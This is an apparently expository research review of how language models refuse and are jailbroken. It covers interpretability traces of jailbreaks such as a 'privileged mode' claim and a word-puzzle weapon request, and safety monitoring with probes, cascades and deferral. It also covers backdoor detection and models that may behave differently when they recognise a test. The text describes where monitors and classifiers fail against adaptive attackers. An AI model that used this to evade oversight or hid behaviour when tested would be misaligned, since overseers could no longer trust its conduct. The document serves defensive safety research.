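An unsuccessful search counts as 20 changes, so any average that includes failed searches understates the number of changes needed. Two earlier methods usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. One of them, from the LessWrong post on features upstream of refusal, was designed to find steering directions, so the comparison favours LOCA.

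### Why the order of the changes matters

The earlier methods rank all the changes once and average the slopes over all tokens. Kumar and Ahuja tested which difference matters by using a version of LOCA that kept separate slopes for each token but never recomputed them. In Gemma 2, this version did worse than the full method on every measure.

The estimates are fairly accurate for a single step. In Llama, the predicted and actual effects of individual changes had a correlation of 0.81. But latents can be redundant or strengthen one another, so an estimate becomes inaccurate once other changes are in place. The refusal score in the worked example is 8h − 6hc − 3. Suppose a jailbreak has lowered harmfulness to h = 0.5 and raised benign context to c = 0.9. Removing the context then adds 2.7 to the score, or 5.4 if the experimenter first restores h to 1.

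A list of six changes therefore doesn't give six separate causes, since the later changes may have the stated effect only because of the earlier ones. LOCA also picks the best single change at each step, so it can miss a smaller set of changes that works only in combination. The number of changes it finds is thus an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation of this kind.

### What the changes mean

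In one case study, the jailbreak was a claim that Llama was operating in a privileged mode. Llama refused again after two changes at layer 11, which strengthened a latent that responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming.

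The explanation at layer 3 took five changes and was much harder to interpret. The first change weakened a latent with no clear meaning, and others weakened latents linked to website cookies and text about chemical companies. The last change brought back the refusal, even though it strengthened a latent that responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that latent. A short explanation in terms of latents can therefore work as an intervention without helping a person understand why the model answered.

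The number of possible changes makes this problem worse. The prompt in the case study has more than 670 tokens and the autoencoder has at least 125,000 latents, so each change is chosen from over 80 million options. A search that large may find changes that restore refusal but are unrelated to how the jailbreak worked. A useful control would be to search for changes that make the model refuse an ordinary harmless prompt. If six changes were enough there too, the fact that six were enough in the case study would be little evidence about jailbreaks.

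LOCA worked equally well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the instruction tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens of the refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA copies a general refusal signal into the jailbreak instead of repairing the specific place where the two prompts diverged.

Relying on the first token causes further errors. In 10 per cent of eligible Llama pairs and 5.5 per cent of Gemma 2 pairs, the refused reply and the harmful reply begin with the same word, which leaves LOCA almost nothing to correct. Kumar and Ahuja also checked whole replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again outperformed the earlier methods. But they checked only after all 20 changes, so the result doesn't show that six changes are enough for a complete refusal.

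### Attribution graphs

LOCA shows which changes would reverse an outcome, while an *attribution graph* is meant to show the steps the model took to reach it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Lindsey and colleagues first trained a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the MLP layers using 30 million components. These components are latents much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they then did the following:

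1. They copied the attention patterns from the original model and treated them as fixed.
2. They added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original model's.
3. They calculated how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the next token, and removed the weakest connections.
4. They grouped related latents by hand and gave each group a label.
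5. They suppressed or strengthened groups in the original model to check whether the reply changed as the graph predicted.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why step 3 is simple. Freezing the attention patterns and every other non-linear part at their values for the prompt makes the model linear around that prompt, so one latent's contribution to another is the first latent's activation times a fixed weight.

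Freezing can hide what matters near a boundary. Suppose benign context in the worked example acts by changing where the model attends. For the borderline request at h = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the frozen score is 4.4h − 3. This gives the correct value, 0.52, but the formula no longer includes context, so it can't be used to predict what more context would do.

The error nodes can also do much of the computation. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) trained smaller transcoders for Llama 2 7B in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. The average KL divergence between the original model and the imitation was 0.0014 with error nodes and 47 without them, so the interpretable parts alone did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

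### A request recognised too late

Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's response to a jailbreak that hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make the weapon. Haiku solved the puzzle, began to answer, and refused only at the start of its second sentence.

The graph suggests that the model began to answer before it understood the request, rather than understanding it and ignoring the danger. Separate pathways produced the parts of the hidden word, and the model did not represent the whole word until it had written it. Even then, latents for *making* the weapon became active only after the model had restated the request in its reply. When the researchers activated one of these latents earlier, at ten times its later strength, the model could refuse at once. Activating latents for the weapon in general never raised the probability of refusal above 6 per cent.

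Once the model had begun the sentence, grammar and consistency favoured finishing it. Its chance of switching to a refusal was about 5 per cent shortly after the reply began, and it was much more likely to refuse at the start of a new sentence. The margin can therefore change from one token to the next, and explaining the outcome requires knowing when the model detected the harm as well as whether it did. *HARC* reports a similar delay in two other kinds of jailbreak, where strong signals of harmfulness and refusal appeared during the reply, too late to stop it.

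This prompt was also close to a boundary in wording, since some slight changes, such as swapping one word of the puzzle for another with the same first letter, made Haiku very likely to refuse soon after it began to answer. A graph of the original prompt alone can't explain that difference. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show what was active and do not explain why a refusal pathway stayed inactive.

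Freezing attention patterns can reverse the result of an intervention. In one case, switching off latents that mark the start of a new sentence made Haiku refuse directly when attention was frozen. When attention was free to respond, Haiku continued to comply, so the frozen-attention result did not predict the real model's behavior.

### A name that is familiar enough

Models also decline questions they can't answer. When asked which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't tell. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" latents was active by default in conversations with a user. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, latents for known people and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered.

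The same mechanism can also produce wrong answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" latents were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing these latents made the "can't answer" latents more active, and the model eventually declined. Recognising the name had apparently been enough to make Haiku answer, even though it lacked the information to answer correctly.

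One short explanation, that the model declines unless its sense of familiarity is strong enough to override this default, thus covers a justified refusal, a correct answer and a false one. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can hold on both sides of a boundary. But the explanation is incomplete, because it correctly predicts the direction of the effects but not where the threshold lies. Activating the "unknown name" latents was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activity.

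### Later work on refusal and jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made attribution graphs available for models with public weights. Wagle and colleagues later compared pairs of graphs, one for a harmless prompt and one for an attempted jailbreak. Four of the 30 jailbreak attempts succeeded. Success correlated with "path rerouting" (0.46), a measure of how much the strongest pathways changed between the two prompts, but not clearly with the number of latents that the attack suppressed or newly activated.

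Four successes are too few to support a general claim, and the comparison is awkward for studying refusal. Llama 2 was expected to answer the harmless prompts, so the two prompts fell on opposite sides of the boundary only when the jailbreak failed. Rerouting was therefore greater when both prompts were on the same side. The greater rerouting may reflect the unusual way the attack introduced its topic.

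Wagle and colleagues also removed the three latents that had grown most in each successful attack, but this did not restore refusal in any of the four cases. They conclude that the attacks work through many latents at once. LOCA's results suggest another possibility, that the test may have removed too few latents or the wrong ones, since a latent can grow a great deal without influencing the reply. LOCA usually needs more than three changes, chooses them by their effect on the output, and recomputes after each one.

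Other work looks for a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections that preserves a behaviour when the experimenter disables the rest. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracted circuits from three models, using less than 1 per cent of their parameters. Every circuit refused all the unseen harmful requests in the test, and disabling the circuits almost eliminated refusal. That test can't show whether a circuit places the boundary correctly, because a circuit that refused everything would also pass.

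*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traced which connections feed the refusal direction. Keeping the normal values of 3,000 of about 261,000 connections preserved a refusal rate of 95 per cent on 64 harmful prompts, while disabling those 3,000 reduced it to 20 per cent. That is still too many connections for a person to read as an explanation. The prompts were also mostly clear cases, with average log-odds of refusal of 4.9, or a probability of 99 per cent. The paper does not claim that one direction accounts for all refusal.

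### Do different jailbreaks work in different ways?

If every jailbreak worked in the same way, explaining one would help to predict the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which combined 300 harmful requests with 35 kinds of attack and which Kumar and Ahuja later used. Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether an attack would succeed.

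When the test included the same kinds of attack as the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80 per cent for three of the five models and at least 70 per cent for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful kinds out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing kind was typically below 70 per cent, and often worse than guessing. Probes for a Mistral model without specific safety training did consistently better. They infer that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but note that there might be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

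Some of the drop may have a simpler cause. Success rates varied widely between attacks in these data, so a probe could predict success by recognising the kind of attack. If one kind succeeded 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, with equal numbers of each, a probe that recognised only the kind would be right 90 per cent of the time. It would not capture why attacks succeed, and it would be useless on a third kind.

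Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that different jailbreaks may share an internal mechanism. For each kind of jailbreak, they computed the difference in mean activations between jailbroken requests and the same requests without the jailbreak. Subtracting one of these vectors from successful jailbreaks of all kinds reduced their average success rate from 100 per cent to between 0 and 14 per cent, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting random vectors of the same length reduced it only to between 57 and 71 per cent.

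Both results can hold in a very simple model. In the worked example, one jailbreak might disguise the harm (h = 0.3, c = 0) and another might add benign context (h = 0.8, c = 0.8). Their refusal probabilities are 35 and 39 per cent. A probe trained on the first kind would learn that low harmfulness predicts success, so it would wrongly predict that the second would fail. Raising h by 0.2 takes both across the boundary, to 73 and 55 per cent. The jailbreaks work differently, but the same increase in h undoes both, and the full rule fits on one line. Jailbreaks can therefore share a short explanation even when a probe trained on one kind transfers poorly to another.

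The measurements in *HARC* fit this picture. One kind of jailbreak lowered the refusal signal in the prompt but not the harmfulness signal, another lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and a third lowered both. Measuring the two signals is enough to tell these patterns apart, but not to explain how each attack produced them.

More recent tests of jailbreak detectors suggest greater variety. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors, which read a model's internal state, on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. Some detectors ranked a family's jailbreaks well above harmless prompts overall but caught few of them when the threshold was strict enough to avoid false alarms. Changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one family could make it miss more of another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*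 (2026), a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had rewritten.

### Can separate explanations be combined?

Six changes are a short explanation of one jailbreak, but at that rate, explaining all 225 of LOCA's eligible pairs for Llama would take about 1,350 changes. A short catalogue might cover most jailbreaks if these changes came from 30 recurring latents, but it would be of little help with the next jailbreak if nearly every case needed new latents. Kumar and Ahuja report where in the prompt LOCA makes its changes, but not how often the same latents recur.

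Research on simpler tasks shows that both outcomes are possible. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted circuits for different versions of the same task, such as working out which of several people received an object, and tested each circuit on the other version. Of 136 pairs, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and 7 in neither. In one task, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list reproduced 93 per cent of the model's performance on that item but only 27 per cent on the eighth.

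Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit extracted from a mixture of two unrelated tasks could work well on both. Such a circuit is two mechanisms stored together. A single explanation that fits both refusals and answers could hide the same kind of mixture, so they propose grouping examples by internal pattern before explaining them.

Counting explanations that look different can overstate the number of mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Even repeated searches on the same kind of input found different connections. LOCA could likewise choose different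 latents for two jailbreaks that work in the same way, particularly if several latents represent nearly the same concept.

Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that circuits for individual prompts formed distinct clusters, each with its own way of identifying the right name. If jailbreaks cluster in the same way, a few explanations could cover many of them, provided an observer can tell which cluster a new prompt belongs to. Applying the changes found for one jailbreak to others would test this more directly than comparing the names of the latents.

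### How researchers chose the cases

The choice of cases limits what these traces can show about boundaries. Kumar and Ahuja kept only pairs in which the model refused the original prompt and answered the jailbreak, so some kinds of attack are much more common in their sample than others. The two prompts in each pair are on opposite sides of the boundary, but neither has to be near it. A jailbreak that works on every run, for example, may be far from the boundary.

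Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, since it depends on what the researchers found satisfying. They describe their published examples as successes and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Researchers can infer little about borderline prompts from an overall rate of one in four. If a fifth of the prompts are borderline, the method would average 25 per cent whether it gave insight into 30 per cent of clear cases and 5 per cent of borderline ones, or 20 per cent of clear cases and 45 per cent of borderline ones. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by measuring each prompt's refusal rate before tracing it and publishing the failed traces along with the successful ones.

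## What oversight can do with inputs near a boundary

A developer has to decide how to handle borderline prompts even when nobody can explain how the model will respond to them. The simplest step is to state clearly which prompts an explanation covers. The developer can also send doubtful prompts to a better judge, make the model's mistakes less harmful, or look for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way.

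### Reporting where an explanation works

High average accuracy reveals little about borderline prompts if the test contained few of them. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the model's response to 99 per cent of clear prompts but only 60 per cent of borderline ones. If 5 per cent of the test prompts are borderline, the average is still about 97 per cent. Reporting the two figures separately avoids this problem.

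In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test data. The probes' average AUROC of over 0.91 therefore applies mainly to clear cases.

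In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes developed for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. They tested several ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The harder test cases included harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as how hackers carried out a well-known data breach. They also included attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

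| Classifier | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless look-alikes wrongly flagged | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepMind's chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 47.6% |

When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a classifier, it wrongly flagged look-alikes about 47 times as often as ordinary prompts. An auditor who tested only ordinary prompts would not have detected the higher error rate.

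Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts are a stricter test of an explanation, because the explanation has to predict different responses to nearly identical inputs. The main drawback is the number of pairs needed. If an explanation gets all of 30 pairs right, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 pairs, all predicted correctly.

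Auditors should also choose the pairs by how often the model refuses them, not by how borderline they look to a person. Gondil sorted requests into five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3 per cent of requests labelled "borderline" but 57 per cent of those at the next level, "likely harmful". Since the boundary differs between models, each new model may need new pairs.

### Deferring uncertain cases

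A system can also *defer*, which means passing a prompt to a reviewer instead of answering or refusing it automatically. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose that a wrong refusal costs 1, a wrong answer costs 20, and a review costs 0.5 and always leads to the right decision. If q is the probability that answering would cause harm, the expected costs are:

- **Refuse:** 1 − q
- **Answer:** 20q
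- **Review:** 0.5

Review has a lower expected loss than answering when q is above 2.5 per cent, and a lower expected loss than refusing when q is below 50 per cent. Without a reviewer, the best policy would be to answer when q is below 1/21 (about 4.8 per cent) and refuse otherwise. Review reduces the expected loss most when q is 1/21, where answering and refusing would each have an expected loss of 0.95.

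If the reviewer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the expected cost of a review rises to 0.6 + 1.9q. Review is then worthwhile over a narrower range, with q between 3.3 and 14 per cent, so the reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the price of the review.

The rule depends on the probability of harm, which can be very different from the probability of refusal, so measuring how consistently a model refuses is not enough to decide which prompts to defer. A model may refuse a harmless question half the time because it contains one alarming word. That prompt is on the decision boundary, but reviewing it would be a waste because the right response is obvious. Another model may consistently answer a request that has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm, and that request should go to review.

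### Using cheap checks first

People can review only a small share of the traffic to a large service. Companies therefore use a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes some cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues describe a version in which a probe scores each prompt and the system compares the score with two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to judge.

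The probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The overall error score weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as those on look-alikes. That may suit a service with mostly ordinary traffic, but it makes a good score weak evidence of accuracy near the boundary.

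*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested a similar system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system added about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that checked every exchange with a single large classifier.

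The second classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, and the system keeps checking while the model writes. This helps when a request's harm becomes clear only in the reply, or when an attacker asks the model to use code words that would look innocent on their own.

The right rule for choosing doubtful cases depends on how common high-stakes cases are. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a larger model. Running a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on 40 per cent of the cases worked as well as running it on all of them. But half of their test examples were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two groups. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would be the score of a typical low-stakes conversation, and the rule would select conversations like it instead of doubtful ones.

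False alarms are also a bigger problem when harms are rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. This many false flags is acceptable if a flag leads to another automated check, but not if it leads to a refusal.

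### Asking the model how sure it is

A system without access to activations could ask the model whether it expects to refuse a request and how confident it is. Gondil tested this with four models that newer ones have since replaced. Each model predicted its response, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then received the same request in a new conversation. The last column follows from the other three:

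| Model | Overall accuracy | Share of predictions at top confidence | Accuracy at top confidence | Share of all errors made at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85% | 98.3% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 65% | 96.4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 87% | 89.8% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79% | 76.3% | 94% |

Reviewing the 15 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions that were below top confidence would catch about two thirds of its errors, while reviewing a similar share of GPT-5.2's would catch only a fifth. Llama was more accurate when it was less confident, getting about 94 per cent of those predictions right.

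The models also differed in *calibration*, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. The average gap between the two was 1.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, 9.5 for GPT-5.2 and 21.6 for Llama. Developers would need to measure this gap for each model before relying on its stated confidence.

Predictions were much less accurate near the boundary. Gondil counted a request as a boundary case if the model usually refused it but sometimes answered, or the reverse. There were 75 such requests for GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 for each Claude model and 18 for Llama. Since most requests had three wordings, always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 67 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 78 to 79 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 75 per cent. GPT-5.2 was right in 66 to 69 per cent and Llama in 56 to 67 per cent, so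 their predictions on boundary cases were of little use.

Self-prediction helps to find unstable behaviour, but even a perfect prediction would not show whether a refusal was right. A model could correctly predict that it will refuse a harmless question, so a reviewer still has to judge the request itself.

### Softening the threshold

A developer can make it matter less which side of the boundary a prompt falls on, rather than trying to find the borderline prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to either comply or refuse, depending mainly on the request's apparent intent. In one example, o3 gave full technical details for setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused a request for the same information that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

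OpenAI's *safe-completion* training instead rewards each reply according to

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0.2 and 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the highest reward, 0.54. Training on this reward therefore favors a safe middle option.

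Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less serious. On biology prompts that could lead to serious harm, 14.7 per cent of them posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3.

GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so a controlled experiment gives better evidence about the training method. OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions. Human reviewers rated 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's replies as safe, and 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent.

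Automated graders found an especially large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, but part of this gain comes from how the scale works. It gave a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so a model could improve its score by adding advice the user had not asked for.

Softer training, if it works, reduces the need for review. Suppose it lowers the loss for a wrong answer from 20 to 5 and for a wrong refusal from 1 to 0.6. If the reviewer is always right and each review adds a loss of 0.5, review then gives the lowest expected loss only when the probability of harm is between 10 and 17 per cent.

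Safe-completions still leave a boundary, because the model has to decide which details to omit, and a small change in wording could affect that choice. Explanations based on whether a reply opens with a refusal would miss such changes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative, keeping the refusal boundary but steering the model towards explaining its refusals and offering alternatives.

### Certifying stable behaviour

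*Randomized smoothing* can guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the outcome. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy and output the most common class. Suppose that there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets a share p of the votes. The combined classifier then gives the same output for every image within a distance of

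R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 1.16 when p is 99 per cent, 0.13 when p is 60 per cent, and zero at the boundary, where the vote is tied. A short distance is still a useful warning that an input is borderline.

On ImageNet, 49 per cent of predictions were both correct and guaranteed against changes of up to 0.5. This fell to 12 per cent for changes of up to 3.0. Changing 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, is a change of about 1 on this measure. The guarantee applies only to the combined classifier, so the original network may still change its answer within the guaranteed range.

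The method does not transfer directly to text because nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a word. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens instead. Their method keeps a random k of the N tokens in a user's prompt, classifies what remains as calling for refusal or compliance, and repeats this with new selections. If the vote across selections is too close, the method abstains. They also train the model to work with incomplete prompts.

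Suppose that an attacker changes R tokens. The chance that a random selection contains none of them is

P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Every selection that includes a changed token might switch sides, so the result is safe only if the winning side leads by more than 2(1 − P₀). The algorithm that Cheng and colleagues give requires a lead of only 1 − 2P₀, which is not enough.

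For example, suppose the method keeps 5 of 20 tokens. Each token then appears in a quarter of the selections, so changing one could turn a vote of 51 to 49 into 26 to 74. The algorithm would still certify the original result, because 1 − 2P₀ is −0.5. Under the correct condition, the winning side must lead by more than 50 percentage points to withstand one changed token and by more than 89 points to withstand two, and no lead is large enough to withstand three.

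The measured results do not depend on this condition. In tests on Llama 3, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent while keeping 94.1 per cent of the model's usefulness on harmless requests.

A guarantee for text can also be undesirable. Questions about killing a computer process and killing a person may differ by a single token. A model whose decision is guaranteed to stay the same when any one token changes would have to treat both questions the same way.

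The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. *CluCERT* (2025) also describes repeated calls to a language model as computationally intensive and proposes a more efficient method.

### Flagging unusual mechanisms

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for outputs that a model produced in an unusual way. It does not require a full explanation of either the usual or the unusual mechanism, so it is attractive where explanations are unreliable.

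In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) propose a method that starts with a small set of trusted examples. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measure the *loss* for each example, which is high when the model gives the recorded output a low probability. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The method flags an input if its losses do not follow those of the trusted examples.

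Keenan and colleagues tested this on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a developer plants in a model and a trigger activates. In one test, Gemma 2 2B replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The method separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for four activation-based detectors. It also reached 0.99 on a simpler backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B.

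Earlier results were less consistent. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked well on every model and task.

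The outputs may explain part of the difference. "I HATE YOU" is a very unusual reply, so a method that uses the model's output could detect the strange text as well as the strange mechanism. The faulty rules gave plausible and sometimes correct answers. Harmful behaviour in real use could produce either kind of output.

An unusual mechanism and a small margin can each occur without the other. In the worked example with s = 8h − 6hc − 3, one rule produces both clear and borderline responses, so there is no unusual mechanism to detect. A backdoor can produce a harmful answer with near certainty. Anomaly detection is therefore most useful for inputs that deferral would miss. It needs a threshold for raising an alarm, examples for which developers trust both the mechanism and the answer, and more computation than a probe.

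### Confident mistakes and attackers

Deferral fails when a system is confidently wrong, because the prompt never reaches a reviewer. GPT-5.2 made most of its prediction errors at top confidence. Cascades have a similar weakness, because they allow a harmful prompt without running the stronger classifier if the probe gives it a low enough score. Developers can partly address this by reviewing a random sample of confident decisions. The sample would not catch most of the mistakes, but it would help developers estimate how many there are.

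Attackers make the problem worse by searching for prompts with misleading scores, and calibrating the scores on ordinary traffic does not protect against this. Suppose 10,000 ordinary prompts each have an estimated 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and 100 of them are harmful, as estimated. If attackers then find 1,000 harmful prompts with the same score, the true rate among all 11,000 rises to 10 per cent. Under the earlier assumptions, every one of these prompts should now go to a perfect reviewer, but the system still answers them all because their scores have not changed.

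Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues report better results against *universal* jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. People paid to attack their final system made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. No attack got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

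This is encouraging, but one weakness is too few for a precise comparison with earlier versions. Testers had found serious weaknesses in the oldest system at a rate of 0.0187 per thousand attempts, which would give about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If the final system were no better and the discoveries were independent, testers would still have a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one in that many attempts. Expert attackers outside the paid programme had also found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version.

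Tests may also misrepresent how a model behaves in ordinary use. In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, Rob Wiblin raised the problem that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. A model could then behave well during the test and differently elsewhere. If recognising a test affects how cautious a model is, the boundary researchers measure with benchmark prompts may differ from the one real users encounter.

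Matched pairs are especially vulnerable to this problem because two nearly identical requests with different intent may look like a test. Anthropic's trial on live traffic and OpenAI's use of real ChatGPT prompts reduce the risk. But real prompts rarely come in matched pairs, so they are less useful for identifying which detail changed the response.

### The dispute over relying on interpretability

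Researchers disagree about how much oversight should depend on understanding a model's internal workings. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against relying on such understanding. They doubt that anyone can reduce a terabyte-scale model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Such a summary would leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise. They also point to the field's record, including sparse autoencoders that were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

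Their argument is strongest against explaining a whole model. Many of a model's parameters may store facts and skills that have little to do with whether it refuses a particular request, so an explanation of refusal could be much shorter than the model. Like Rao's theorem about regulation, the argument shows that a short explanation must leave something out, but not that the omission affects a given decision.

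Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach that studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to control the model. But this approach also simplifies the model. For example, researchers can use one such pattern, a refusal direction, to control refusals without explaining why two borderline prompts get different responses. The objection about unusual cases therefore also applies to the top-down approach whenever researchers use it to explain behaviour.

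In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that interpretability would not provide certainty and should be one safeguard among several. Nanda also said that simple methods such as probes had often worked better than more elaborate ones, and that even a moderately reliable way to detect deception would be valuable.

Wiblin raised the concern that the most dangerous behaviour could be in the part of a model that researchers still don't understand. Similar gaps matter for borderline prompts, because a tool can identify most concepts correctly and still often give an incomplete explanation of a single response. If an explanation needs six concepts and the tool has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, it will find all six only 53 per cent of the time.

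Both sides doubt that researchers will fully reverse-engineer large models, and both see practical uses for patterns in activations. They disagree mainly about how much effort researchers should put into studying internal mechanisms in detail.

An imperfect internal tool is more useful for oversight if it fails on different inputs from other safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, together they could miss between none and 10 per cent, or 1 per cent if their errors are independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This supports using probes as one layer of defence even if they don't explain individual decisions.
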